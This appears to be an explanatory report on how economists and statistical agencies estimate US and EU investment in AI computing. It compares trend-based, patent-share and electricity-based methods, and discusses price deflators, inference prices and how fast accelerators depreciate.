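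An agency almost has to split a building's cost by its intended use. Work on the campus's $150 million building counts as investment before the servers arrive, so the agency has no server costs to base a share on. The OECD has companies report the full cost of a research building when they pay for it, even if no research has started. An agency could likewise use the planned servers to split the building's cost. If the plans put 80 percent of server spending into accelerators, it would record $120 million of the building as AI investment at the start.

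Plans are easier to collect than logs, but companies can also slant them more easily. A company raising money from investors who like AI might call a general-purpose data center an AI campus, and one facing local opposition to AI might call an AI data center general-purpose. The agency can make this harder by relying on records that companies create for other reasons. BEA's *Personal Consumption Expenditures* describes a similar method for estimating household spending on leased cars. For the latest year, BEA combines the number of leases registered to individuals with an estimate of average spending, which doesn't require data on where people drive. The equivalent for a data center would be the budget code on the purchase order, since the operator's finance department needs to know which line of business is paying.

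The agency can then check plans against logs. Suppose operators say they will use 90 percent of accelerator time for AI, but the logs for the first full year show 80 percent. For the campus's $600 million of accelerators, the AI share would be $480 million instead of the planned $540 million. The agency could keep the published $540 million, correct the stock, and multiply the next year's planned AI shares by 8/9. This multiplier works only if the gap between plans and use stays fairly steady. It may not, because operators will probably move more machines to other work than they planned when demand for AI disappoints.

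Buildings also need checking over a longer period than servers, because a data center may house several generations of machines. Each refit can change the balance between AI and ordinary work. The share the agency assigned at construction is out of date once the first servers are replaced, so each refit is a natural time to revise how the building is counted in the capital stock.

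## Existing estimates of AI computing investment and why they differ

Economists at central banks, the OECD and a few research groups have estimated AI investment. Most take official totals and subtract what they think would have been spent without AI, or multiply the totals by an estimated AI share. One estimate starts from the electricity that data centers use. The results range from a few tens of billions of dollars to a few hundred billion, largely because the estimates measure different things.

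### Spending above the old trend

The most widely copied method comes from the Federal Reserve Board. Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data*, fitted a trend to US business investment in computers from 2015 to 2022 and extended it to 2025. They treated everything above the trend as data center equipment and added BEA's figure for data center buildings:

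data center investment = (computer investment − trend) + data center structures

Spending on the buildings rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025. The economists ended the trend in 2022 because construction spending took off in 2023. They report that ending it a year earlier or later gives similar trends.

The result depends much more on how computer investment would have changed after 2022 without the boom, which nobody can observe. The table applies two simple baselines to the annual figures that FRED published in February 2026. One holds computer investment at its 2022 level of $160.3 billion, and the other lets it grow 5 percent a year.

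| Year | Computer investment (billion dollars) | Excess over a flat baseline | Excess over a baseline growing 5 percent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 149.1 | −11.2 | −19.2 |
| 2024 | 178.7 | 18.5 | 2.0 |
| 2025 | 270.8 | 110.5 | 85.2 |

Raising the assumed baseline growth rate by five percentage points lowers the 2025 estimate by about $25 billion. If the baseline assumes computer investment grows 10 percent a year, the excess over the baseline falls to about $57 billion. If the baseline is held flat at the 2023 level, the excess rises to about $122 billion. The same official figure for 2025 therefore supports estimates that differ by a factor of about two.

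In FRED's April 2026 data, computer investment in the first quarter of 2026 was 73.3 percent higher than a year earlier, which implies an annual rate of about $386 billion. That is about $226 billion above the flat baseline and $191 billion above the growing one. The gap between the two estimates has widened to $35 billion, but it is a smaller share of the total because investment has risen much faster than any plausible trend. BEA's revision of September 30, 2026 covered all of these years, including 2022. Raising the 2022 figure by 1 percent without changing 2025 would lower the 2025 excess over the flat baseline by only $1.6 billion.

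Results for the early years of the boom are much less believable. With 5 percent baseline growth, the method attributes only $2 billion of 2024 investment to data center equipment, and a negative amount in 2023, even though the large technology companies that Carpinelli and colleagues track spent $245 billion on capital projects worldwide in 2024. The estimates are probably too low because other businesses bought fewer computers after buying many in 2021 and 2022. If their purchases fell $20 billion below the baseline in 2024, the true figure for data center equipment would be $22 billion. The method counts all computer spending above an assumed baseline as data center spending, so it is accurate only if other businesses' purchases match that baseline.

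Inflation also affects a baseline set in dollars. The price index for everything that US residents, businesses and governments buy rose at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (BEA 2026). At that rate, a baseline that is flat in dollars assumes that the ordinary economy buys less each year.

### A check against construction projects

Brandsaas and colleagues checked their trend estimate against records of individual building projects from Dodge Construction Network, a company that tracks construction plans. The records run from 2003 to September 2025. The economists found that a project's stated value usually covers its equipment as well as its building.

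They estimated three things from past projects. About 33 percent of planned data centers never get built. The others start construction after about 11 months on average. The time from start to completion depends on the project's value V, in billions of dollars:

months to build = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln(V)

The hypothetical $1 billion campus would take about 19 months to build, and a $10 billion campus about 24. The economists spread each project's cost evenly over its construction, so the $1 billion campus adds about $52 million a month. They then ran 1,000 simulations in which each planned project had a one in three chance of being abandoned, and added up the spending.

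Up to mid-2025, the simulated total was close to the trend-based one. Before BEA had published its figure for computers for the last quarter of 2025, the simulations put data center investment in that quarter at an annual rate of about $180 billion. FRED later showed computer investment of $325.5 billion for the quarter. Subtracting either baseline from that figure and adding $40 billion for buildings gives $180 billion to $205 billion, so the forecast held up well.

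The check is limited because the Census Bureau draws its construction survey from Dodge's records, so the building part of the two totals was likely to agree. The equipment part is a better test, since BEA estimates it mostly from trade data. But Dodge classifies a project as a data center whatever runs inside it. Agreement between the two methods is therefore evidence that the trend method finds data centers, but it doesn't show how much of them is for AI. Brandsaas and colleagues describe their series only as data center investment.

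Their forecasts also depend on a few very large projects. For the second quarter of 2026, the simulations averaged $370 billion at an annual rate, but the middle 90 percent of them ran from about $240 billion to $450 billion, depending mostly on which giant projects went ahead. For the end of 2027, the average ranges from about $360 billion to $930 billion, depending on how many new plans the economists assumed companies would announce.

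### From data centers to AI

Other researchers describe similar figures as AI investment. Carollo and colleagues, also at the Federal Reserve Board, treat AI-related investment as spending on data centers and the chips and other IT equipment inside them. They focus on generative AI. Demand for it is a reasonable explanation for the jump in spending after 2022, but a data center built in 2025 can also hold servers for websites and databases. They also warn that prices of memory chips and other inputs rose enough to lift headline inflation, so some of the growth in data center spending reflects higher prices rather than more equipment.

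Epoch AI's *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* adapts the Federal Reserve's trend method in two ways. First, it sets the baseline by projecting the 2015–2022 trend in computer investment as a share of GDP, and counts all computer investment above that baseline as AI. If the projected share is flat, the baseline grows as fast as nominal GDP, so it adjusts for inflation automatically.

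The other change adds networking equipment. Most of it falls in BEA's broad communication equipment line, so Epoch AI estimates the data center part from market research. It starts from Arista, a company that makes network switches. Data centers account for 91 percent of Arista's switch revenue, and Arista had 19 percent of the world market for data center Ethernet switches in the third quarter of 2025. Switch revenue of about $7.5 billion a year therefore implies a world market of

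7.5 × 0.91 / 0.19 ≈ $36 billion

Epoch AI assigns 70 percent of this, or about $25 billion, to the United States, based on the rough location of hyperscalers' capital spending. A 50 percent share, which is closer to the US share of the world's data center capacity, would give $18 billion. Epoch AI then adds an estimate for Nvidia's InfiniBand switches, which use a different networking standard.

Computer investment above the growing baseline, data center buildings, and Ethernet switches add up to roughly $150 billion in 2025, or 0.5 percent of GDP. In this rough reconstruction, the total depends on computers rather than networking.

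Epoch AI uses two comparisons to support attributing the above-trend investment to AI. Growth in computer investment since mid-2023 closely tracks net US imports under the customs codes that cover most accelerator hardware, and it tracks the growth of Nvidia's sales to US customers. Both comparisons suggest that accelerators caused most of the rise. Neither gives the level of AI spending, because companies may have cut other computer purchases at the same time, as Epoch AI acknowledges. In that case, the above-trend figure underestimates AI spending.

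### Contributions to GDP growth

Many numbers in news reports are contributions to GDP growth rather than amounts of investment. A category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If computer investment makes up 1 percent of GDP and grows 10 percent in a quarter, or about 40 percent at a simple annual rate, it adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 percentage points to annualised GDP growth.

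The contribution of investment to growth depends on the change in spending, not its level. In the most pessimistic scenario from Brandsaas and colleagues, data center investment falls from $413 billion at the end of 2026 to $357 billion at the end of 2027. That decline subtracts 0.17 percentage points from growth in 2027, even though investment is still twice as high as in 2025. A reader who took the negative contribution as a measure of AI investment would wrongly think the buildout had ended.

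Published contributions also differ in whether they subtract imports:

| Estimate | Period | Categories | Before imports (points) | After imports (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEA's series for computers | 2025, first to third quarter | Computers only | 0.48, 0.38, 0.34 | Not calculated |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | 2025, first to third quarter | All information processing equipment and software | Above 1 in the first quarter | 0.3, 0.6, 0.2 |
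| Brandsaas and colleagues | 2025, fourth quarter to fourth quarter | Data center equipment and structures | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The figures for computers come from FRED's *Contributions to percent change in real gross domestic product*. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate contributions to nominal GDP growth, which includes inflation, while the other two rows are for real growth.

To remove imports, Brandsaas and colleagues assume that 30 percent of data center investment goes into structures, all of them domestic, and 70 percent into equipment, of which 80 percent comes from abroad:

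domestic share = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

The shares come from 2024 data, and the economists call the result a ballpark estimate. It has probably fallen since then, because computer investment has grown much faster than construction. By early 2026, buildings were probably less than a fifth of the total. If they were exactly a fifth, the formula would give 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.36, which would lower every net contribution by almost a fifth.

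Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, economists at the Bank of Italy, used much broader categories. Their measure includes all software and BEA's whole information processing group, which also covers medical instruments and office machines. They found that this investment added more than 1 percentage point to US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 after subtracting technology imports. Across the first three quarters, the net contribution was about 20 percent of GDP growth. They also quote the economist Jason Furman, who attributed 92 percent of the growth in US demand in the first half of 2025 to the same two categories. His figure is compatible with theirs because it measures what Americans bought, including imports, rather than what they produced.

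The Bank of Italy economists also tried the production side of the accounts, adding up the growth of computer manufacturing, data processing and computer systems design. This gave 0.5 points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second, somewhat more than the spending approach. Unlike investment figures, the production approach includes services sold from data centers built in earlier years. But these industries also do a lot of ordinary IT work, and Carpinelli and colleagues say their figure probably overstates AI's part.

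Soto and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board track the buildout more closely by adding data center buildings and power facilities to computers and software. They find that these categories contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 through the first quarter of 2026. The net effect varied considerably between quarters because sharp increases in imports offset much of the investment.

Their import adjustment is the weakest part. Some imported computers go to households, whose purchases aren't investment, so the economists subtract only part of the trade effect. They set the part with a ratio from all traded goods:

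weight = capital goods / (capital goods + consumer goods)

If capital goods make up 60 percent of the two groups' imports, the calculation subtracts 60 percent of the effect of computer imports. But most of the recent surge in computer imports consists of servers, which households don't buy. If the right share is 90 percent and computer imports lower growth by 1 point, the method overstates the net contribution by 0.3 points.

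BEA's related series, final sales of computers, adds net exports to purchases by households, businesses and governments. According to FRED, these sales subtracted 0.31 percentage points from GDP growth in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.09 in the first quarter of 2026, then added 0.37 in the second. The calculation by Soto and colleagues would tend to show a higher contribution for the same quarters, because it subtracts only part of the imports and adds software, one of its two largest positive items. Software investment isn't computing equipment, and it includes payroll systems and video games as well as AI products.

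Estimates depend on which spending categories they count, even before subtracting imports. Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, finds that information processing equipment, software and data centers accounted for 50.2 percent of US growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026. Computers and software alone accounted for 44 percent. Both shares would be much lower after subtracting imports, and both include technology spending that grew for reasons unrelated to AI.

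### Patents as a measure of AI's share

The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* estimates that AI investment in the European Union was €257 billion in 2023, 73 percent of it private. The OECD and the European Commission calculated this by multiplying total spending in each of ten categories by the share they attributed to AI. For computer hardware, software and telecommunications equipment, that share is a country's AI patents divided by its patents in information and communication technology (ICT). For university teachers' pay, it is AI's share of degree programmes, and for ICT specialists' pay, it is the share who work in AI.

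The OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* attributes only €15.3 billion, or 6 percent, of the €257 billion to computer hardware, the item closest to AI computing investment. Skills make up 41 percent, mainly the pay of ICT specialists. Data and equipment make up 37 percent, but most of that is software and databases.

The patent shares produce some odd results for hardware:

| Country | AI patents as a share of ICT patents, 2021 | AI hardware investment, 2023 (million euros) |
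|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 133 percent | 429 |
| Netherlands | 33 percent | 2,569 |
| France | 21 percent | 1,297 |
| Germany | 21 percent | 2,287 |
| Romania | 0 | 0 |

Lithuania's share can exceed 100 percent because the OECD identifies AI patents partly by keywords, and some of those patents fall outside its list of ICT patents. The method puts Lithuania's investment in computer hardware for AI at €429 million, more than the roughly €322 million it invested in computer hardware overall. Romania had no AI patents in the data, so the method puts its investment in computer hardware for AI at zero.

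*Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* explicitly bases these numbers on the assumption that if 15 percent of software patents involve AI, about 15 percent of the software sold does too, and that buyers' spending follows the same pattern. This is hard to defend for servers, because a country can fill a data center with accelerators designed in California and made in Taiwan without filing a patent. The patents also date from 2021 or earlier, before the boom in generative AI.

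The OECD tested how much the patent shares affect the estimates by averaging them with the share of ICT specialists who work in AI. The EU total fell by only 6 percent, to €242 billion, and AI hardware fell from €15.3 billion to €14.2 billion. But Romania's AI hardware rose from zero to €1,475 million, more than France's in the same test. The method is therefore fairly stable for the EU as a whole but unreliable for individual countries. It can also give misleading trends, because estimated spending on data and equipment fell in 2023 largely as a result of a fall in AI's share of patents.

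An earlier estimate by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, also based on national accounts, put EU investment in AI at €12.7 billion to €16 billion in 2020. The OECD's estimate for 2023 is at least sixteen times as large, which three years of growth can't explain. The OECD counted more kinds of spending and attributed larger shares of it to AI. The definition also affects whether the EU has met the target it set in 2018 of €20 billion a year by 2030. Under the OECD's broad definition, investment in 2023 was more than twelve times the target, but the OECD's figure for hardware alone is below it.

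### From electricity to dollars

Korinek and McKelvey avoid the problem of choosing a baseline, because they don't start from computer investment at all. They start with projections of how much electricity AI data centers use. From the power draw of each type of chip, and estimates of how many of each type are installed, they calculate how many hours the chips run. They then multiply the hours by rental prices:

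spending = sum over chip types of (hours of use × hourly rental price)

Suppose a site has 1 gigawatt of power, and each accelerator needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. The site can run about 714,000 accelerators for a combined 6.3 billion hours a year. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that computing is worth about $12.5 billion a year.

For the United States, the method gives:

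| Year | Value of AI computing (billion dollars) | Computing capacity (million H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 36.9 | 1.09 |
| 2024 | 90.5 | 3.41 |
| 2025 | 219.2 | 10.7 |

Korinek and McKelvey compare chips using the H100, an Nvidia accelerator from 2022, as a unit. The value of computing rose by more than 140 percent a year. Capacity rose faster, by more than 200 percent a year, because newer chips deliver more computing per dollar of rent.

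These dollar figures estimate what a year's use of the chips is worth, whether their owners rent them out or use them themselves. They don't measure investment. If the accelerators on the 1-gigawatt site cost $40,000 each, including their servers, investment is $28.6 billion in the year the owner buys them and zero the next year. The rental method gives $12.5 billion in each year they run. If companies stopped buying accelerators tomorrow, investment in them would drop to zero while the value of computing stayed about the same.

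The rental value of computing is far from proportional to the investment in it. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 of Nvidia's newer accelerators costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building. Renting such a rack at large cloud providers' published prices costs $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. A year of rent can therefore exceed the whole investment, so $219 billion of computing in 2025 is compatible with roughly $125 billion to $150 billion of above-trend investment in data centers and their computers. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price for each chip, because large customers rarely pay published prices. Higher prices would raise their total without any increase in investment.

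Their framework for "AI GDP" goes a step further from investment. It treats AI as if it were a separate country that imports chips, electricity and labor and exports AI services. For 2025 the calculation is:

| Component | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services sold to users | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | −11.9 |
| Less labor | −11.3 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

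New accelerators add nothing to AI GDP because they count both as investment and as imports from the rest of the economy, and the two cancel out. If a company opened a $10 billion data center, AI GDP would therefore rise only as the machines began to work.

The figures depend on several guesses. The electricity projections date from 2024, so the 2025 value uses forecast rather than recorded power use. The assumed even split between training and inference doesn't affect the $219 billion, but it determines the first two lines of the AI GDP table. The $164.4 billion is half of the computing value, multiplied by 1.5 to allow for AI companies' margins.

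The researchers also checked their power-based estimates of US spending against global chip sales. The levels match after adjusting for geography, which the researchers regard as informal support for their method. The growth rates agree less well. The sales method shows spending growing 291 percent in 2024, twice the rate of the power method, and 166 percent in 2025. Spending may have grown faster in the rest of the world than in the United States in 2024, or one of the two series may be wrong for that year.

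The power method counts the electricity of AI data centers and the accelerators in them, so it leaves out office laptops and the ordinary servers that run databases. It comes closer than the other estimates to isolating AI computing, but it measures the use of that computing rather than investment in it.

### Cloud growth that would have happened anyway

To find the investment that AI caused, an economist needs to know how many servers cloud companies would have bought without it. The trend method gives only a partial answer. Its baseline includes some cloud growth, because cloud companies were already expanding in the years it covers, but it also includes the AI computing of those years, such as the machines that chose advertisements and recommended videos. Investment above the trend therefore leaves out the AI computing already in the trend and includes any ordinary cloud growth faster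 than the trend.

Ordinary cloud computing could account for a large part of the excess. Carpinelli and colleagues report that the revenues of the three largest cloud providers are growing by well over 20 percent a year, and they think conventional services probably still bring in most of the money. Suppose $60 billion of the $160 billion of computer investment in 2022 was for ordinary cloud servers, and this part grew 20 percent a year while the rest stayed flat. Ordinary investment would then have reached $204 billion by 2025, and the excess would be $67 billion instead of $111 billion. But companies that move to the cloud also stop buying their own servers, so the rest might have fallen. If it fell 10 percent a year, ordinary investment would have been about $177 billion in 2025, and the excess about $94 billion.

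The published accounts don't show which of these cases is right. Soto and colleagues warn that pre-2023 baselines will become less reliable as other changes in computer spending build up. They suggest tracking hyperscalers' capital spending, data center construction and computer investment together. This helps confirm the direction of the boom, but it can't separate AI from cloud computing because all three measures include both.

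| Estimate | What it counts | What it leaves out | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandsaas and colleagues | US computer investment above its 2015–2022 trend, plus data center buildings | Software, servers that companies build for themselves, most networking | AI from cloud growth above the trend, and either from a rise in laptop purchases |
| Epoch AI | The same, with the trend as a share of GDP, plus networking | US companies' data centers abroad, AI already in the trend | AI from cloud growth above the trend |
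| Carollo and colleagues | Data center buildings and the equipment inside them | AI computing outside data centers | AI from all cloud computing in the same buildings, more equipment from higher prices |
| Soto and colleagues | Growth contribution of software, computers, data centers and power facilities, less part of imports | Communication equipment | AI from all cloud computing, ordinary software and unrelated power projects |
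| Carpinelli and colleagues | Growth contribution of all information processing equipment and software, less imports | Data center buildings | AI from all other technology spending |
| *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* | Shares of EU spending on skills, research, equipment, software and other intangibles | Spending in countries without AI patents, for the categories that depend on them | Machines bought for AI from machines bought for cloud computing |
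| Korinek and McKelvey | Rental value of US AI computing in a year | Investment itself, AI on ordinary servers | Training from inference, this year's purchases from older machines |

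## Prices, quality and the quantity of computing

Dollar spending on servers can stay the same while the amount of computing it buys changes. Suppose a cloud provider spends $600 million on accelerator servers this year and $600 million next year. If next year's servers cost the same but do three times as many calculations per second, the provider installs three times as much computing next year. If a shortage instead makes the same servers 50 percent more expensive, it installs a third less.

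Statisticians separate price from quantity with a price index, also called a deflator:

quantity = spending / price index

The division is simple, but the index is hard to build, because the server on sale next year is usually a different machine.

### Matched models and hedonic indexes

A matched-model index tracks the price of the same product from one period to the next. A hedonic index treats a product as a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, and estimates how much buyers pay for each one.

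Suppose a statistical agency collects the prices of many servers in year 1 and finds that this formula fits them:

price = 2,000 + 100 × speed + 20 × memory

| Server | Speed | Memory | Price in year 1 | Price in year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 140 | 200 | $20,000 | $19,000 | −5 percent |
| B | 250 | 400 | Not on sale ($35,000 by the formula) | $28,000 | −20 percent |

A matched-model index leaves out server B because it has no price in year 1, so the index falls by 5 percent. The hedonic formula estimates that price as 2,000 + 100 × 250 + 20 × 400 = $35,000. B is therefore 20 percent cheaper than a server with its speed and memory would have been a year earlier.

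The agency then has to combine the two changes. Suppose customers buy 200 of A in year 1, and 100 of each in year 2. The price of the year 1 purchases falls by 5 percent. The year 2 purchases cost $4.7 million and would have cost $5.5 million at year 1 prices, a fall of 14.5 percent. Since 1996, BEA has averaged two such figures using a Fisher index, the square root of the product of the two price ratios. Here that gives √(0.95 × 0.855) = 0.90, a fall of 10 percent.

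A matched-model index can be accurate without a formula if competition forces down the price of A as soon as B arrives. It is inaccurate when the manufacturer keeps A's price steady and lets customers switch to B.

Hedonic indexes need a lot of data. *BEA Deflators for Information and Communications Technology Goods and Services* (Strassner and Wasshausen, 2021) reports that BEA tried to build one for custom software from more than 8,000 projects. BEA tested dozens of formulas but dropped the idea because the results were "simply too volatile to trust". An index for accelerators could face the same problem, since a few companies sell a small number of models.

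### US computer prices since 1985

BEA first used quality-adjusted computer prices in December 1985. It worked with IBM on indexes for processors, disk drives, printers, displays and tape drives. It used a model's actual price when there was one and a hedonic estimate when the model was not yet on sale.

Two years later, BEA added an index for personal computers, which matched IBM models and relied on BEA's judgment to adjust for new models and other manufacturers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began publishing quality-adjusted producer prices for computers in 1991, and these gradually replaced BEA's own indexes. BLS had larger samples and more precise hedonic formulas, and it published far more often. BEA also created a separate price index for imported computers in 1991. That index matters more now that most servers come from abroad.

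In the resulting series, FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* for computers, prices in 2025 were about 1/7,800 of their 1959 level. The index fell by about 26 percent a year between 1959 and 1964 and by about 21 percent a year between 1995 and 2000, but by only 4 percent in total between 2010 and 2025. In 2025 it rose by 1.6 percent.

Some of this slowdown may come from how agencies measure prices. Korinek and McKelvey cite research by Byrne, Oliner and Sichel showing that official indexes for semiconductors substantially understated how fast quality-adjusted prices were falling. If the same is true of servers, real investment in computers has grown faster than BEA reports. Strassner and Wasshausen's priorities for new price research included software, medical equipment, communication equipment and cloud computing, but not servers.

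An error in server prices affects real investment much more than real GDP. If BEA's index is too high for imported servers, it understates the quantity of investment and the quantity of imports by about the same amount, so the two errors roughly cancel in GDP. Measured GDP growth could therefore be about right while measured growth in installed computing is far too low.

### Cloud services

BEA used to deflate cloud services with the BLS producer price index for data processing and hosting, which had mostly risen since 2016, although hedonic research found that cloud prices had fallen. *Preview of the 2023 Comprehensive Update of the National Economic Accounts* (McCulla, Turner and Mataloni 2023) describes a replacement, which BEA applies from the first quarter of 2016. The new index gives equal weight to the BLS index and quality-adjusted cloud prices from 451 Research, a private data company.

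Suppose cloud providers' receipts stay at $100 million while the BLS index rises by 2 percent and the private one falls by 10 percent. With the old index, the quantity of cloud services falls by about 2 percent. With the new index, which falls by 4 percent, the quantity rises by about 4 percent.

When the customer is a business, this change only moves growth between industries. The cloud provider's real output and the customer's real inputs rise by the same amount, so real GDP stays the same. Real GDP does change when the customer is a government agency or a nonprofit, because BEA values their services by adding up the cost of their inputs, including cloud computing.

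The 2023 change did not affect the index for servers that cloud providers buy, and neither did the 2026 annual update, judging by BEA's list of improvements. The update's new index for households' software, which replaced a consumer price index, uses BLS hosting prices but not the private cloud data. BEA may therefore record a different price change for the same accelerator time depending on whether a business rents it directly or a household pays for it through a subscription.

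### The price of a unit of computing

An H100-equivalent expresses every accelerator as a multiple of Nvidia's H100:

H100-equivalents = chip's calculations per second / H100's calculations per second

A chip three times as fast as an H100 counts as three H100s. This unit makes it possible to add up different chips, but it ignores memory and the speed of the connections between chips. Newer chips improve both, so the unit probably understates progress, as Korinek and McKelvey note. A chip's speed relative to an H100 can also depend on the kind of arithmetic, because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers.

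Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for the United States imply a price per unit:

| | 2024 | 2025 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of AI computing | $90.5 billion | $219.2 billion | 2.42 |
| H100-equivalents | 3.41 million | 10.7 million | 3.14 |
| Value per H100-equivalent | about $26,500 | about $20,500 | 0.77 |

The price of a unit of computing therefore fell about 23 percent from its 2024 level (2.42 / 3.14 = 0.77). BEA's index for all computers fell at close to this rate in the late 1990s, so national accountants have handled price declines of this size before.

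The 23 percent fall in accelerator rents is not a direct substitute for BEA's index, which measures the purchase price of everything from laptops to servers. But the gap between them is large enough to change estimates of real investment. US investment in computers rose by 52 percent in 2025 in current dollars, and by 49 percent after adjusting with BEA's index. If half of the 2025 spending went on accelerator servers, and their price fell by 23 percent instead of rising by 1.6 percent, real investment rose by about 73 percent.

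Korinek and McKelvey also held the rental price of each type of chip constant over time. The 23 percent therefore comes entirely from companies switching to newer chips, which cost less per calculation. In this example, a company runs 100 older chips that count as one H100-equivalent each, then adds 100 newer chips that count as three:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, rents constant | Year 2, older chips get cheaper | Year 2, shortage raises all rents by 40 percent |
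|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly rent, older chip | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.33 | $2.80 |
| Hourly rent, newer chip | | $4.00 | $4.00 | $5.60 |
| Total rent per hour | $200 | $600 | $533 | $840 |
| H100-equivalents | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Rent per H100-equivalent | $2.00 | $1.50 | $1.33 | $2.10 |

If rents stay constant, the price per unit of computing falls by 25 percent although no chip gets cheaper. A matched-model index would show no change. If the older chip's rent falls until that chip offers the same value as the newer one, as normally happens in a competitive market, the price per unit falls by 33 percent. In a shortage, the price per unit rises by 5 percent despite the better chips.

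The shortage case is realistic. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that H100 rental prices rose 40 percent in early 2026, as demand for AI services jumped and newly funded AI companies competed for chips. Carollo and colleagues think prices of data center goods may keep rising for a while because demand exceeds production capacity. BEA's index for computers rose 3.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED, after barely changing in the previous quarter. These index figures predate BEA's September 2026 revision.

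At that point the index was 5 percent higher than a year earlier, while spending on computers was 73 percent higher. Higher prices explain only a small part of the growth in spending, unless the index misses much of the increase in server prices. But an estimate for 2026 that kept using old rental prices would understate spending and wrongly show the price of computing still falling.

### The price of an answer

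Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the price of AI output falls by about 94 percent a year. Their estimate comes from a different index, which covers inference, the computing that runs a finished model for its users.

Korinek and McKelvey build their price index from weekly prices that Demirer and colleagues collected on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Demirer and colleagues sorted the models into tiers by their scores on standard benchmark tests and recorded the cheapest price in each tier for a million tokens of text sent to a model. Korinek and McKelvey combine all tiers' monthly price changes with the Fisher formula. A new top tier joins the index a month after it first appears, when there is an earlier price to compare with.

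This means the price per token falls by about 97 percent a year, so each year a dollar buys roughly 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so a dollar buys 35 / 2.2 ≈ 16 times as many answers, and the price per answer falls by about 94 percent.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods cut the computing needed to train a model to a given performance by about two thirds a year.

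| Price measure | Question it answers | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|
| BEA's index for computers | What do computers of a given quality cost to buy? | +1.6 percent |
| Rent per H100-equivalent | What does a given amount of AI computing cost? | −23 percent |
| Training methods | How much computing does it take to train a model of a given quality? | about −65 percent |
| Inference deflator | What does AI output of a given quality cost? | −94 percent |

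The inference deflator includes the gains from cheaper hardware. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing and 16 times as much output, the remaining factor of about 12 comes mostly from better algorithms, which let smaller models match older, larger ones. Some of it could come from sellers cutting their profit margins, but Korinek and McKelvey assume margins stayed about the same.

That factor of 12 does not belong in a measure of equipment investment. Suppose a company buys $100 million of identical servers in each of two consecutive years, and during the second year its engineers find a way to get 12 times as much output from each machine. The company bought the same amount of equipment both years, but using the inference deflator would make the second purchase appear many times larger. It would also leave out the twelvefold gain in output from the first year's servers, which required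 no new investment.

Crediting the servers would also count the improvement in the wrong asset, because the accounts already record the engineers' work as research or software. An economist studying why AI output had grown would then attribute the engineers' discovery to the purchase of machines. Applying the inference deflator to all US investment in computers in 2025 would turn a 52 percent increase in spending into a 24-fold increase in measured equipment.

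The inference deflator has limits even as a measure of output. The blog Conversable Economist points out that hedonic adjustments measure how much a product has improved, not how much buyers value the improvement. Extra speed and capability may be worth a lot at first and much less later. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between benchmark scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. The index also follows the cheapest model in each tier, though many customers pay more for a newer or better-known one.

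The effect of this adjustment is clearest in their figures for "AI GDP", which was $251 billion in 2025 but $31.2 trillion when measured in 2023 prices, about as much as the whole US economy produces. The larger figure is what AI output in 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices, at which people would have bought far less of it. It does not mean that AI produced close to half of the country's goods and services that year. The same problem affects the $7.8 million laptop, but that gap developed over 66 years.

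### How long accelerators last

A country's capital stock depends on how fast old machines lose their value as well as on new purchases:

stock = last year's stock × (1 − depreciation rate) + new investment

The depreciation rate depends mainly on the service life, the time a machine stays useful. According to *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), investors publicly dispute the service lives of five or six years that some companies use for accelerators. Writing off $600 million of servers in equal annual amounts reduces a company's reported pre-tax profit by $100 million a year over six years, or $200 million a year over three.

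The table calculates the stock of AI equipment at two depreciation rates. Dividing the factor of 1.65 that BEA uses for data assets by the service life gives a rate of 55 percent for a three-year life and 27.5 percent for a six-year life. The investment figures for the first three years are rounded from the excess of US computer investment over its 2022 level, and the 2026 figure assumes that the first-quarter pace lasts all year. The figures for 2027 and 2028 describe a hypothetical slump. For simplicity, the table starts with no AI equipment and assumes constant prices.

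| Billion dollars | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New investment | 20 | 110 | 230 | 100 | 100 |
| Stock with a three-year life | 20 | 119 | 284 | 228 | 202 |
| Stock with a six-year life | 20 | 125 | 320 | 332 | 341 |

During the boom, the assumed service life makes little difference to the estimated stock, because most of the equipment is new. In 2026 the estimate based on a six-year life is only 13 percent above the one based on a three-year life. When investment drops, the stock shrinks by a fifth in 2027 with a three-year life but keeps growing with a six-year life. By 2028 the six-year estimate is 68 percent higher, and it would end up twice as high if investment stayed at $100 billion a year.

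Second-hand prices give some evidence about the right rate. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected eBay prices for two older Nvidia accelerators up to March 2026:

| Accelerator | Release date used | Price in March 2026 | Total fall | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | May 2018 | $60 | 99.4 percent | about 48 percent |
| A100 | May 2020 | $1,900 | 84.2 percent | about 27 percent |

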